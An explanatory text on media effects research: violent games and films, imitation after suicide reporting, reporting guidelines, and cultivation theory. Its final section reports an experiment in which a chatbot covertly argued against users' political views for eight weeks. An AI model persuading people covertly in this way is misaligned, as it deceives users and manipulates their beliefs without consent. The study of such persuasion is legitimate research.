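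Przybylski and Weinstein found a raw correlation of 0.08 between the time teenagers spent on violent games and their aggressive behaviour. When they adjusted for sex and for how aggressive the teenagers said they generally were, it fell to 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.10. They concluded that the link was too small to matter.

According to the reanalysis, the original study adjusted for too much. If violent games make teenagers generally more aggressive, then adjusting for general aggression removes the effect the study was looking for. It would be like testing whether rain makes pavements slippery by comparing only pavements that are equally wet. The reanalysis also criticises the measures of aggression and exposure. It found a positive relationship between violent games and aggression after coding the games in more detail and dropping the disputed adjustment.

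The objection to the adjustment is sound, and it makes the figure of 0.01 hard to interpret. But even the raw correlation was only 0.08, far below the 0.21 that Przybylski and Weinstein had taken from earlier surveys. The new coding came after the data and the original result were public, so the reanalysis lacks the main protection of a registered report. Its argument and methods closely match those of Miles-Novelo's 2022 dissertation, *Media effects research*, which Anderson supervised, so it is not independent of the debate either. Most importantly, a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether the games cause aggression or aggressive teenagers choose the games.

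### When television came to town

Studies outside the laboratory avoid artificial measures but have other problems. Until 1973, a Canadian town in a valley had no television reception. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns, one with a single channel and the other with several. Observers watched 45 children in the three towns' playgrounds before Notel got television and again two years later. Williams's book *The Impact of Television* (1986) reports that physical and verbal aggression rose in Notel but did not rise significantly in the other towns.

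Bad reception, rather than the residents' wishes, had kept television out of Notel, so this was a natural experiment. But it involved only one such town, so anything else that happened there in those two years could explain the change. Before Notel had television, its children were also about as aggressive as those in the other two towns, which is puzzling if years of viewing make children aggressive. And television displaces other activities, so the study could not show whether violent programmes were responsible. When television reached the island of St Helena in 1995, Tony Charlton and his colleagues found no general increase in bad behaviour among its children.

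*Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) used publishers' records of exactly how long people played *Apex Legends* and *Outriders*, two violent shooting games. In three surveys over six weeks, 2,580 of these players rated how often they had felt angry on a scale from 1 to 7. Playing an hour a day more than usual predicted a change in anger of about −0.01 points for *Apex Legends* and −0.02 for *Outriders* over the next two weeks. At those average rates, changing the rating by half a point would take at least 25 extra hours of play a day, which is impossible.

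The estimates are less precise than this suggests. For *Apex Legends*, the upper end of the interval is an increase of about 0.3 points for each extra hour. Fewer than 3 per cent of the players the publishers invited agreed to take part, and only about a quarter of the sample remained by the third survey. The participants were mostly men, with an average age of 33, so the results provide little evidence about children. Anger also differs from aggression, since most angry people do not hit anyone.

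### Violent films and fewer assaults

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna looked directly at crime. They used the fact that the cinema audience for violent films varies greatly from weekend to weekend, depending on which blockbusters are showing. If violent films make people aggressive, police should record more assaults on days when more people watch them.

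In American records from 1995 to 2004, violent crime was lower on days when more people watched violent films. For every extra million viewers, it fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between six in the evening and midnight, and by a larger percentage between midnight and six in the morning, after the films had ended. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

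Assaults fall during the evening because people sitting in a cinema can't get into a fight outside a bar. The fall after midnight probably happens because violent films attract young men, who commit a large share of assaults, and an evening at the cinema usually involves less alcohol than an evening in a bar.

Violent films may still arouse their viewers. Suppose that out of every 100,000 young men, 30 commit an assault after an evening in a bar, 10 after a gentle film and 12 after a violent one. A laboratory experiment comparing the two films would correctly show that violence raises the risk by a fifth. But if a violent blockbuster draws men who would otherwise have been in bars, assaults among them fall from 30 to 12 per 100,000. The experiment measures only the effect of the film's content, while the crime figures also depend on what viewers would otherwise have done that evening.

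Laboratory experiments also create the conditions in which arousal is most likely to matter. The experimenter provokes participants within minutes of the film or game and gives them an easy way to retaliate. Outside the laboratory, most people go home after a film without anyone provoking them, and their excitement soon fades.

The crime figures are useful for deciding whether to show a violent film on a particular weekend. Dahl and DellaVigna found no rise in assaults over the following three weeks, so the films do not seem merely to have postponed assaults. But their method could not detect an effect that takes years to develop, so the figures are a poor guide to what watching violent films throughout childhood might do.

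## Suicide reporting and imitation

Police record fewer assaults on weekends when large audiences watch violent films, but suicides tend to rise in the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide. Researchers call this rise the Werther effect. Stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis may help protect against suicide, which researchers call the Papageno effect.

Most suicidal crises pass, and help is available at any hour. In the UK, people can call Samaritans free on 116 123, and in the United States they can call or text 988.

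### From Goethe to Phillips

In Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a young man ends his life after the woman he loves rejects him. People said that young readers were imitating him, and some countries banned the book (Romer, 2020, *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*). The evidence was anecdotal, and without regular counts of deaths nobody could check whether suicides had risen.

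The American sociologist David Phillips named the effect in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974). He compared the number of suicides after front-page suicide stories in *The New York Times* between 1947 and 1968 with the number at the same time in neighbouring years. Suicides rose after 26 of the 33 stories. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 26 rises would occur by chance about once in 1,500 times. Suicides rose more after stories with more coverage, and mainly in the areas where newspapers had carried the story.

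### The 2020 meta-analysis

More than 150 studies have since looked for the effect. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled the results of those that met strict criteria. Each study had to compare the number of suicide deaths, not attempts or thoughts, before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of no more than two months. The team excluded studies of particular groups, such as teenagers, because researchers may report only the groups in which they found an effect. It also excluded data from before the end of the Second World War and studies of deaths that another study had already counted.

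The main analysis used 20 of the 31 remaining studies, those with a moderate risk of bias. None of the 31 had a low risk. A rate ratio, like a relative risk, compares the rate of suicide after the reports with the rate otherwise expected.

| What the media reported | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
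| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

The celebrity studies typically covered the following 28 days. The University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020) converts the 13 per cent into deaths for the UK, where 6,507 people died by suicide in 2018, or about 542 a month. A 13 per cent rise would mean about 70 more deaths in a month, with an interval of about 43 to 98.

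The true average may be lower. Small or null results seem to be missing from the celebrity studies, a sign of publication bias. Three of the 14 studies also examined the same event, the 2014 death of the actor Robin Williams. Keeping only the best of those three reduced the estimate to 10 per cent, or about 54 deaths a month in the UK. But some of the "celebrities" were regional politicians few people knew, so a very famous person's death could have a larger than average effect.

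The near-zero result for general reporting is the change in suicides for each extra article, usually measured over a single day. For ten extra articles, it is compatible with anything from a 3 per cent fall in suicides to an 8 per cent rise, so it doesn't rule out an effect. These studies also counted every kind of article together, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones could have cancelled out.

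Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2023), in *Is the narrative the message?*, tried to separate them, using 6,367 articles that appeared in the Toronto media market from 2011 to 2014. They classed an article as potentially harmful if it reported a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide and the method used. Potentially protective articles offered, for example, hope or sources of help, and mentioned no suicidal act. Suicides tended to rise in the four weeks after harmful articles and fall after protective ones. But the analysis treated articles from the same week as independent events. Four years contain only about 208 weeks, so the study provides much weaker evidence than 6,367 independent events would.

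### Why researchers rely on counts of deaths

Researchers cannot ethically show people stories about suicide to see whether more of them die. Suicide is also too rare for a trial to be practical. In the UK, about eight people per million die by suicide in a month, so a trial would need roughly 120 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13 per cent rise.

Researchers therefore use time series of daily, weekly or monthly death counts. They fit a model to the counts from before a news event, allowing for long-term trends, seasonal patterns and the tendency of neighbouring months to have similar counts. They then use the model to forecast how many deaths would have occurred without the event.

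Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, forecast 16,849 suicides in the United States from August to December 2014. The actual number was 18,690, an excess of 1,841, or 10.9 per cent. (The paper's own figure of 9.85 per cent divides the excess by the actual number of deaths instead of the expected one.)

Such figures cannot show whether the people who died had seen the coverage, so other explanations need checking.

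### Rival explanations

Suicides can cluster by chance. In a country with 100 suicides a month, the count typically varies by about ten from chance alone, so a rise of 13 after one celebrity's death would be weak evidence of imitation. Chance is a poor explanation for the American excess in 2014, because a total of 16,849 would typically vary by only about 130.

Researchers may choose to study a celebrity's suicide because deaths seemed to rise after it. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, on South Korea, warns that earlier studies used single or self-selected cases and often did not report how they chose them. In the 2020 meta-analysis, the average rise was 17 per cent in studies of one celebrity and 8 per cent in studies of several. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that the single cases were mostly well-known entertainers, whose deaths affect more people. That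 is plausible, but choosing cases because deaths seemed to rise would produce the same difference.

A rise in suicides after a celebrity's death could have another cause, such as a recession. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, reduced this problem by using daily figures from South Korea for 2005 to 2018. Suicides rose by an average of 16.4 per cent within a day of the reports. People reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own sex, and deaths by the celebrity's method increased. A recession would not start on the day of the news or affect mainly people of the celebrity's sex.

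Publicity might also only bring forward deaths that would have happened soon anyway. If so, a fall should follow the rise, and studies that stop after a month could miss it. In the five months after Williams's death, the total number of suicides was far above the forecast. Moving a death from October to August would not change that total, so the excess is evidence against the idea that publicity only brought deaths forward by a few weeks. Deaths could still have been brought forward by longer than that, and other causes have more time to affect a five-month total than a one-month total.

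Another possibility is that heavy coverage makes coroners more willing to record doubtful deaths as suicides. Recorded suicides would then rise, while deaths recorded as accidents or of undetermined cause would fall by the same number. Researchers can check for this by counting all these deaths together.

The 30 per cent rise in deaths by the reported method helps with only some of these problems. There is no reason to expect chance or a recession to increase deaths by the method in the news more than deaths by other methods. But news coverage might lead someone already close to suicide to die sooner and by that method, or make a coroner more alert to it. People might also change method without any increase in deaths overall.

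The total matters because it helps show whether people only switched methods. Suppose the reported method normally accounts for 135 of the UK's 542 suicides a month. A 30 per cent rise would add about 41 deaths by that method. If people had only switched methods, the total would still be 542. If the total instead rose by 13 per cent, it would be about 612, so there would also be about 29 extra deaths by other methods. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from partly different studies. But a rise in both the total and the reported method is hard to explain unless imitation led to some additional deaths.

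Imitation after suicide reports may involve more than the observational learning in the Bobo doll experiments. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that people may identify with the celebrity who died, come to see suicide as a more normal response to difficulties, or think of the method more readily. Identification would explain why studies have found no increase in suicides after the suicide of a famous person the public saw as a villain.

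Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, modelled suicidal thoughts and deaths as if they spread like an infection. They found large but temporary increases in this spread after Williams's death and after two celebrity deaths three days apart in 2018. Their model assumes that contagion occurs and estimates its strength, so it does little to exclude the rival explanations.

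### Fictional portrayals

The evidence on fiction is much weaker. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found only 12 usable studies, six of deaths and six of attempts:

| Outcome | Studies included | Rate ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Two with moderate risk of bias | 1.18 | 1.09 to 1.27 |
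| Deaths | All six | 1.18 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| Attempts | Two with moderate risk of bias | 1.33 | 0.84 to 2.09 |
| Attempts | All six | 1.25 | 1.07 to 1.47 |

Both of the better studies of deaths examined the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, so the figure of 18 per cent is an estimate for that series and not for fiction in general. Members of the review team had led both studies. The review also found signs of publication bias.

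Only one of the four weaker studies of deaths found an increase. It examined a German television drama about a student's suicide, first broadcast in 1981 and repeated in 1982. Many of the other programmes mixed deaths with attempts and rescues, which might have different effects. In 2019 Christopher Ferguson, the psychologist who doubts that violent games cause aggression, published a meta-analysis that found no evidence that people imitate suicides in fiction. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it combined laboratory experiments with death statistics and omitted several key studies.

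### The dispute over 13 Reasons Why

Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl, at the end of March 2017. Jeffrey Bridge and his colleagues reported that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 rose that April and exceeded the forecast for the rest of the year. They found the increase only among boys.

Romer argued that a story about a girl should have affected girls more than boys. Suicide among young men aged 15 to 19 had also risen by 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017, too much for one programme to have caused. When he removed the long-term trend from the same data, boys' suicides were still unusually high in April, but they had been just as high in March, before the release. Girls' suicides rose slightly in April, but that could have been chance.

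Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that their models had already accounted for trends, and also for seasonal variation, which Romer's had not. They pointed out that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They also noted that a second team had found an increase among both sexes when it included people up to 19. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that it is hard to believe trailers would have as large an effect as the series itself.

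*Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023), a systematic review, describes two further studies with conflicting results. In Ontario, 264 people under 30 died by suicide in the nine months after the series' release, 40 more than expected. The increase was similar in both sexes, but deaths by the method shown in the series did not rise. In 2022 Romer analysed American data for ages 10 to 29 and found no effect after adjusting for trends and seasons.

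Romer's tests for imitation are whether deaths rise at the right time, among people similar to the character and, where researchers can check, by the same method. The evidence on celebrities fits all three fairly well. The evidence on *13 Reasons Why* does not, since the American rise among boys may have started too early and the Ontario rise did not involve the method shown. The series may have contributed to some deaths, but researchers cannot use monthly totals to separate its effect from an increase already under way.

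A change in the total also would not show how different viewers reacted. In a survey that Romer co-wrote, some vulnerable people who watched the whole second season were less suicidal afterwards than non-viewers, while vulnerable people who stopped partway were worse off. But viewers chose for themselves whether to stop, and those who were already getting worse may have been more likely to do so. Netflix has since removed the suicide scene from the first season.

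### Stories of hope and recovery

In Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, Papageno plans to end his life, but others persuade him not to. A 2010 study named the protective effect of such stories after him. Researchers can test stories of recovery in randomised trials, unlike news of deaths, because they have no reason to expect the stories to cause harm.

Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled individual results from such trials. Participants read or watched either a story about someone who had coped with a suicidal crisis or something unrelated, such as an article about vaccination. The main outcome was suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), and none of the trials measured deaths.

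In six trials with 569 vulnerable participants, the stories reduced suicidal ideation by 0.22 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.39). Among all 1,138 participants in the same trials, the reduction was 0.06 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

The result is encouraging but tentative. The researchers decided to focus mainly on vulnerable participants only after registering their plan, and the larger group showed no clear benefit. Participants often counted as vulnerable just for scoring above the median on a questionnaire. Most of the trials measured suicidal ideation indirectly, for example by asking about reasons for living, and half of the eight trials in the wider review tested people immediately afterwards. Members of the review team had run all eight. Still, the trials suggest that such stories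 are unlikely to harm vulnerable people, which matters because some well-meant campaigns seem to have harmed them.

The best-known evidence on deaths comes from a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic about a young man in crisis who calls for help. The song's title was the number of the national suicide prevention line at the time. *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) examined the periods when the song had most public attention. According to MedUni Vienna's *Media coverage of how people overcome crises can reduce suicide rates* (2021), over 34 days the line received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9 per cent) and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5 per cent).

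The study was a time series, not an experiment, and the Suicide Prevention Resource Center cautions in its summary that the study does not establish cause. There was one fewer death for every 40 extra calls. If the calls alone explained the fall, about one in 40 extra callers would otherwise have died within weeks, which seems high. The song could also have helped people who never called, but the data cannot show this.

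Stories of recovery are scarce in ordinary news. Hawley and colleagues found 355 protective articles in Toronto and 2,882 potentially harmful ones. One man interviewed for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* (2026) said he had never seen even a small paragraph in a newspaper about someone overcoming suicidal thoughts.

### What reporting guidelines ask

The World Health Organization first published guidelines for journalists on reporting suicide in 2000. It wrote the latest edition, which has 14 recommendations, with the International Association for Suicide Prevention in 2023. The two organisations ask journalists to say where people can get help, give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and report stories of coping. They also ask journalists to take particular care over celebrities' deaths and interviews with bereaved people, and to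 recognise that covering suicide may affect journalists themselves.

Under the other eight recommendations, journalists should not make suicide the top story or repeat such coverage unduly, and should not describe the method, the place or the contents of a note. They should also not romanticise suicide, present it as a solution, reduce it to a single cause, use sensational headlines, or add photographs, recordings or social media links.

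### Whether guidelines save lives

In the classic case, suicides on Vienna's underground railway rose and newspapers covered them dramatically. In 1987, Austrian experts issued reporting guidelines and newspapers changed their coverage. The psychiatrist Gernot Sonneck and his colleagues found that suicides and attempts on the underground fell by roughly three-quarters within months and stayed low. The timing and the lasting fall suggest that the change in reporting helped. But the experts acted because numbers were unusually high, so some fall was likely anyway, and a fall in one place does not show how many lives were saved overall.

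*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After media guidelines appeared, articles were 33 per cent more likely to leave out the method of suicide (interval 15 to 53 per cent) and 56 per cent more likely to educate readers about suicide (30 to 88 per cent). Most other practices, including sensational headlines and photographs, showed no clear change.

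Only three of the studies counted deaths, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their pooled rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with anything from a 16 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. The effect of even perfect guidelines might be hard to detect by counting deaths. If two celebrity suicides a year each raised deaths by 13 per cent for a month, preventing both rises would cut the annual total by only about 2 per cent.

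Austria had the largest fall in suicides of the three, but that study compared 17 years before the guidelines with 18 years after, and much else changed over that time. Differences between regions of the country are better evidence. The effect was clearest where newspapers worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. National trends alone would not explain that difference, although those regions may have differed in other ways too.

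### Journalists' objections

Some journalists argue that the evidence is too weak to justify changing how they report suicide. Others stress their duty to inform the public, and many are wary of outside control. Scotti Requena and colleagues attribute the disappointing results in Canada partly to opposition from the media.

The objection about evidence is fair for some recommendations. Researchers have seldom tested whether leaving out photographs, for example, affects deaths on its own, and the 2020 meta-analysis found no clear harm from suicide reporting in general. The objection is much weaker for the advice on celebrities and methods, which death records from several countries support. A newspaper can also report that a public figure died by suicide without describing how.

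Newspapers vary widely in how they report suicide. *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* (2025) compared 150 articles from Canadian broadsheets with 150 from Israeli tabloids. A quarter of the Canadian articles and nearly two-thirds of the Israeli ones mentioned a suicide method. The kind of newspaper may explain some of that gap.

Guidelines are usually voluntary. In an editorial accompanying the 2020 meta-analysis, David Gunnell and Lucy Biddle of the University of Bristol called for regulation of some aspects of reporting. Other experts have tried to win journalists' support by involving them in developing guidelines. Journalists and mental health experts jointly wrote Canada's *Mindset* guidelines, which Whitley and Careau (2025) describe in *Good News?*. Australia also developed its guidelines with the media, and reporting there improved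 in areas where other countries made little progress, including coverage of celebrity suicides.

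## Television viewing and beliefs about the world

Cultivation theory is the idea that years of heavy television viewing gradually shape people's beliefs about the world. This is a much slower effect than the one studied in research on suicide reporting, which looks for changes in the weeks after a particular story. George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the theory from the late 1960s. He thought the fear caused by violent programmes might matter more than the aggression. Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, quote his 1981 testimony to Congress that fearful people are easier to control and may even welcome repression if it promises to make them feel safer.

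### Counting violence and questioning viewers

Gerbner's method begins with counting what appears on television. In *Violence profile no. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) analysed 1,674 American dramas, comedies and cartoons from 1967 to 1979. Four in five contained violence, meaning that a character hurt or killed somebody or credibly threatened to. Evening programmes had about five violent acts an hour, and weekend children's programmes had nearly 18.

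The researchers then wrote survey questions with a "television answer", the one closer to life as shown on television. For example, they asked whether about one or about ten people in every 100 are involved in some kind of violence in any given week. "Ten" was the television answer, because about 30 per cent of television characters were involved in violence.

The cultivation differential is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. Heavy viewers typically watched for more than four hours a day and light viewers for less than two. In a national survey in March 1979, 98 per cent of heavy viewers and 94 per cent of light viewers agreed that crime was rising, a differential of +4. The same survey asked whether elderly people were more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime, which was false:

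| Age of respondent | Share who agreed | Cultivation differential |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 71% | −3 |
| 30–54 | 74% | +4 |
| 55 and over | 75% | +13 |

The difference between heavy and light viewers among older people was one of the largest Gerbner's group had found, and it came mainly from those who had not been to college.

A television answer can be correct. Recorded violent crime, for example, was rising in the late 1970s. On the question about weekly violence, both answers may be far too high. Gerbner and his colleagues cited official figures of 0.32 violent crimes a year for every 100 people, or about one person in 16,000 in a given week. Even the highest figure they cited, 3.3 a year, is only about one in 1,600 a week. But "some kind of violence" could include a shove that nobody reports, so the question has no clear right answer. A differential shows that heavy and light viewers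 disagree, but doesn't show that television has misled anyone.

### The mean world, mainstreaming and resonance

Gerbner's best-known measure, the Mean World Index, combines three questions: whether most people would take advantage of you if they could, whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people, and whether people mostly look out for themselves. Heavier viewers were more mistrustful, with a correlation of 0.12.

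White respondents who watched more television were more mistrustful, but non-white respondents who watched more were less mistrustful (r = −0.10). Non-white respondents were more mistrustful on average, so the two groups differed less among heavy viewers than among light ones. Gerbner and his colleagues called this mainstreaming, and argued that heavy viewing draws people with different outlooks towards a shared one.

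They also proposed resonance, in which television has more influence on people whose own lives resemble what it shows. Among low-income city dwellers, who presumably lived in more dangerous areas, the correlation between viewing and an index of five questions about crime was 0.26, or 0.13 after adjusting for other characteristics. Among high-income city dwellers, it was 0.05 before adjustment and zero afterwards.

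### How easily examples come to mind

Gerbner's group regarded cultivation as a social process and paid little attention to how it worked in a viewer's mind. The psychologist L. J. Shrum explained this using the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. When people estimate how common something is, they often judge by how easily examples come to mind. Few people have seen a murder, but people who watch crime dramas can recall dozens of fictional ones, and they seldom consider where a remembered example came from.

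This account predicts that heavy viewers will answer such questions faster because they have more examples ready, and Shrum and Thomas O'Guinn found that they did. It also predicts that reminding people of television will make them discount examples that came from it. In a 1998 experiment by Shrum, Robert Wyer and O'Guinn, heavy viewers gave higher estimates than light viewers in ordinary conditions, but not after questions that drew attention to their viewing. Shrum later found that the difference also disappeared when he asked people to think carefully before answering.

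These experiments are good evidence about how people use what they remember from television. But they randomly assigned only the reminders and instructions, not the viewing, so heavy and light viewers could still have differed for reasons other than television. The account also explains estimates of frequency better than it explains mistrust, because judging whether people are selfish takes more than counting examples.

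### Hirsch's reanalysis and Gerbner's reply

Heavy television viewers tend to be poorer and less educated than light viewers, and poorer, less educated people may have good reasons to be fearful or mistrustful. Gerbner's early reports dealt with this mostly by adjusting for one characteristic at a time, for instance by comparing heavy and light viewers of the same age, and then those with the same education. But people of the same age still differ in education, income and where they live.

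In two articles in 1980 and 1981, the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner had used. After he adjusted for several characteristics together, the association with viewing largely disappeared. Hirsch also separated people who never watched television from light viewers and found that the non-viewers tended to be more fearful and alienated, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Michael Hughes reached similar conclusions about the adjustments. In Toronto, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald had already found that viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime.

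Gerbner and his colleagues replied that non-viewers were a small and unusual group, and that real associations could exist within groups even when the average was near zero. They had already accepted that the overall link between viewing and alienation seemed to disappear when several controls were applied at once. But among people with some college education, the correlation stayed at 0.14 after adjustment. They interpreted this as mainstreaming, because educated people were the least alienated to begin with. They thought the Toronto results reflected resonance, in which residents of dangerous areas got a "double-dose" of the same message from television and from the street.

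The point about averages is sound, but the evidence for it was weak. The figure of 0.14 comes from about 240 people, so its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.26. Researchers who divide a survey by education, income, race, age and city size will also find some associations by chance.

### A theory that fits opposite results

Suppose that 40 per cent of light viewers in a safe suburb and 70 per cent of light viewers in a dangerous district are afraid of crime. Mainstreaming and resonance could lead to these figures for heavy viewers:

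| | Light viewers | Heavy viewers, mainstreaming | Heavy viewers, resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe suburb | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Dangerous district | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| Gap between the areas | 30 points | 0 points | 40 points |

With mainstreaming, the differentials are +15 and −15, so the overall association is zero if the areas have equal populations. With resonance, the gap widens. If heavy viewers were more afraid than light viewers by the same amount in both areas, that would be ordinary cultivation. Almost any pattern could therefore count as support for the theory, except no difference anywhere. Gerbner and colleagues wrote that both positive and negative correlations could be evidence of cultivation.

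In their 1979 survey, 84 per cent of both light and heavy viewers with low incomes gave the television answer when asked about their own chances of encountering violence. Among people with higher incomes, only 62 per cent of light viewers did, while heavy viewers were almost as pessimistic as poorer people. The researchers called this mainstreaming, but acknowledged that it might be a ceiling effect, in which poorer people's answers had little room to rise. Yet on an index that included the same question, the association with viewing was strongest among low-income city dwellers, a pattern the researchers called resonance. Both processes might be real, but the theory did not predict that poverty would weaken the association in one analysis and strengthen it in the other.

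Gerbner also rejected experiments, the usual alternative. He argued that nearly everyone lives with television, which leaves no comparable unexposed group, and that television may keep beliefs stable instead of changing them. His objection is reasonable, but it removes another way to disprove the theory. As with stereotype threat, defenders could make the theory testable by predicting the pattern of results in advance. Romer, one of several scholars who responded to an essay on the theory's fiftieth anniversary, still considers mainstreaming one of the theory's most important features. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure*, he thinks cultivation researchers have yet to appreciate it fully.

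### What a correlation of 0.1 can show

The association is small but consistent. In 1997 Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation studies and found an average correlation of 0.091. In 2021 Erik Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 separate samples and found an average of 0.107, which had changed little over the decades. Morgan was one of Gerbner's co-authors in 1980, so neither analysis was independent of Gerbner's group. In the 2021 analysis, smaller samples had larger effects, which is often a sign of publication bias. But chance alone is unlikely to explain an association found across so many samples and years.

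A correlation of 0.1 can mean that mistrust is ten percentage points more common among heavy viewers than among light ones. A difference of that size could matter in a country of millions, but only if television causes it.

A single overlooked influence could instead produce the correlation between viewing and fear. If living in a dangerous area had a correlation of 0.3 with viewing and 0.35 with fear, viewing and fear would have a correlation of about 0.1 even if neither affected the other. Fear of going out may also lead people to stay at home and watch television. Jamieson and Romer point out that nearly all the studies in the 1997 meta-analysis questioned people only once, so they could not show whether the viewing or the fear came first.

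The correlation could also understate television's influence. People remember their viewing hours badly, and three questions measure mistrust only roughly. If only 60 per cent of the variation in each measure reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.17 would appear as about 0.1. Light viewers also watch some television and talk to people who watch more. If television made everybody equally fearful, comparing heavy with light viewers would not show the effect. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore compatible with no effect, a small effect or, less plausibly, a larger one shared by the whole population.

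### Following people and countries over time

Gerbner and his colleagues questioned 349 pupils at a New Jersey school repeatedly over three years. Pupils who watched more television in the second year were more fearful and mistrustful in the third, after adjustment for IQ, family background and their earlier answers. This is better evidence than a single survey, but according to a footnote in the 1980 report, the relationship also ran the other way, from fear and mistrust to later viewing. The study also found an apparent case of mainstreaming in a group of only about 70 boys. Heavy viewing went with rising fear among those who had been less afraid and falling fear among those who had been more afraid.

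Jamieson and Romer compared years instead of individual viewers. Their team counted violent scenes in 475 hours of popular American police, legal, medical and western dramas from 1972 to 2010. They matched these counts with Gallup polls that asked people whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. After removing long-term trends and allowing for the national crime rate, fear was higher in years when the dramas were more violent. Differences between heavy and light viewers cannot explain this, because the make-up of the population hardly changes from one year to the next.

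People were no more likely to say that local crime had risen in years when television was more violent. This fits poorly with Gerbner's view that viewers become afraid because they come to see the world as dangerous, and with Shrum's mechanism. But Gallup asked whether there was more crime than a year earlier, not how common crime was. The analysis also had only 25 years of data on fear, and it could not show whether the people who became afraid had watched the programmes. Because it removed long-term trends, it tested for a quick response to a year's television more than for the slow build-up Gerbner described.

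A natural experiment in Italy concerns news instead of drama. Nicola Mastrorocco and Luigi Minale studied the switch to digital television, which reached regions on different dates and drew viewers away from channels that covered crime heavily. Concern about crime then fell, mainly among older people. The dates of the switch were unrelated to how fearful people were, so this is stronger evidence of cause than any of the surveys. It supports the claim that heavy crime coverage in the news makes people worry about crime, which is narrower than Gerbner's claim.

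### Streaming and social media

Gerbner assumed that most people watched whatever was on, and that the three big American networks all told much the same stories. Streaming weakens both assumptions, because one subscriber can watch only murder mysteries and another only baking contests. Cultivation researchers have long disagreed about whether to measure total viewing or particular genres. Several American surveys that Jamieson and Romer cite linked fear of crime to news or crime programmes more than to total hours. The 2021 meta-analysis, however, found a stronger average association for total viewing than for particular genres. That association had weakened over time, as we would expect if viewers no longer all see similar programmes.

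In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) found an average effect size of 0.123 across 66 samples. It was larger in studies of particular kinds of content than in studies of general use, and larger among younger people. Social media users choose whom to follow, and platforms select posts to suit them, so users' existing beliefs probably influence what they see even more than on television. A correlation is therefore even weaker evidence of causation here than it is for broadcast television.

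### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers can randomly assign slow, repeated exposure if they control the medium. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did this with chatbots and 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

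| | Change in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Slow exposure had very little effect here, even though the chatbot was meant to persuade people and most television dramas are not. But comparing it with one conversation may exaggerate the lasting difference, because persuasion often fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of a conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 points right afterwards to 1.9 points when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026.

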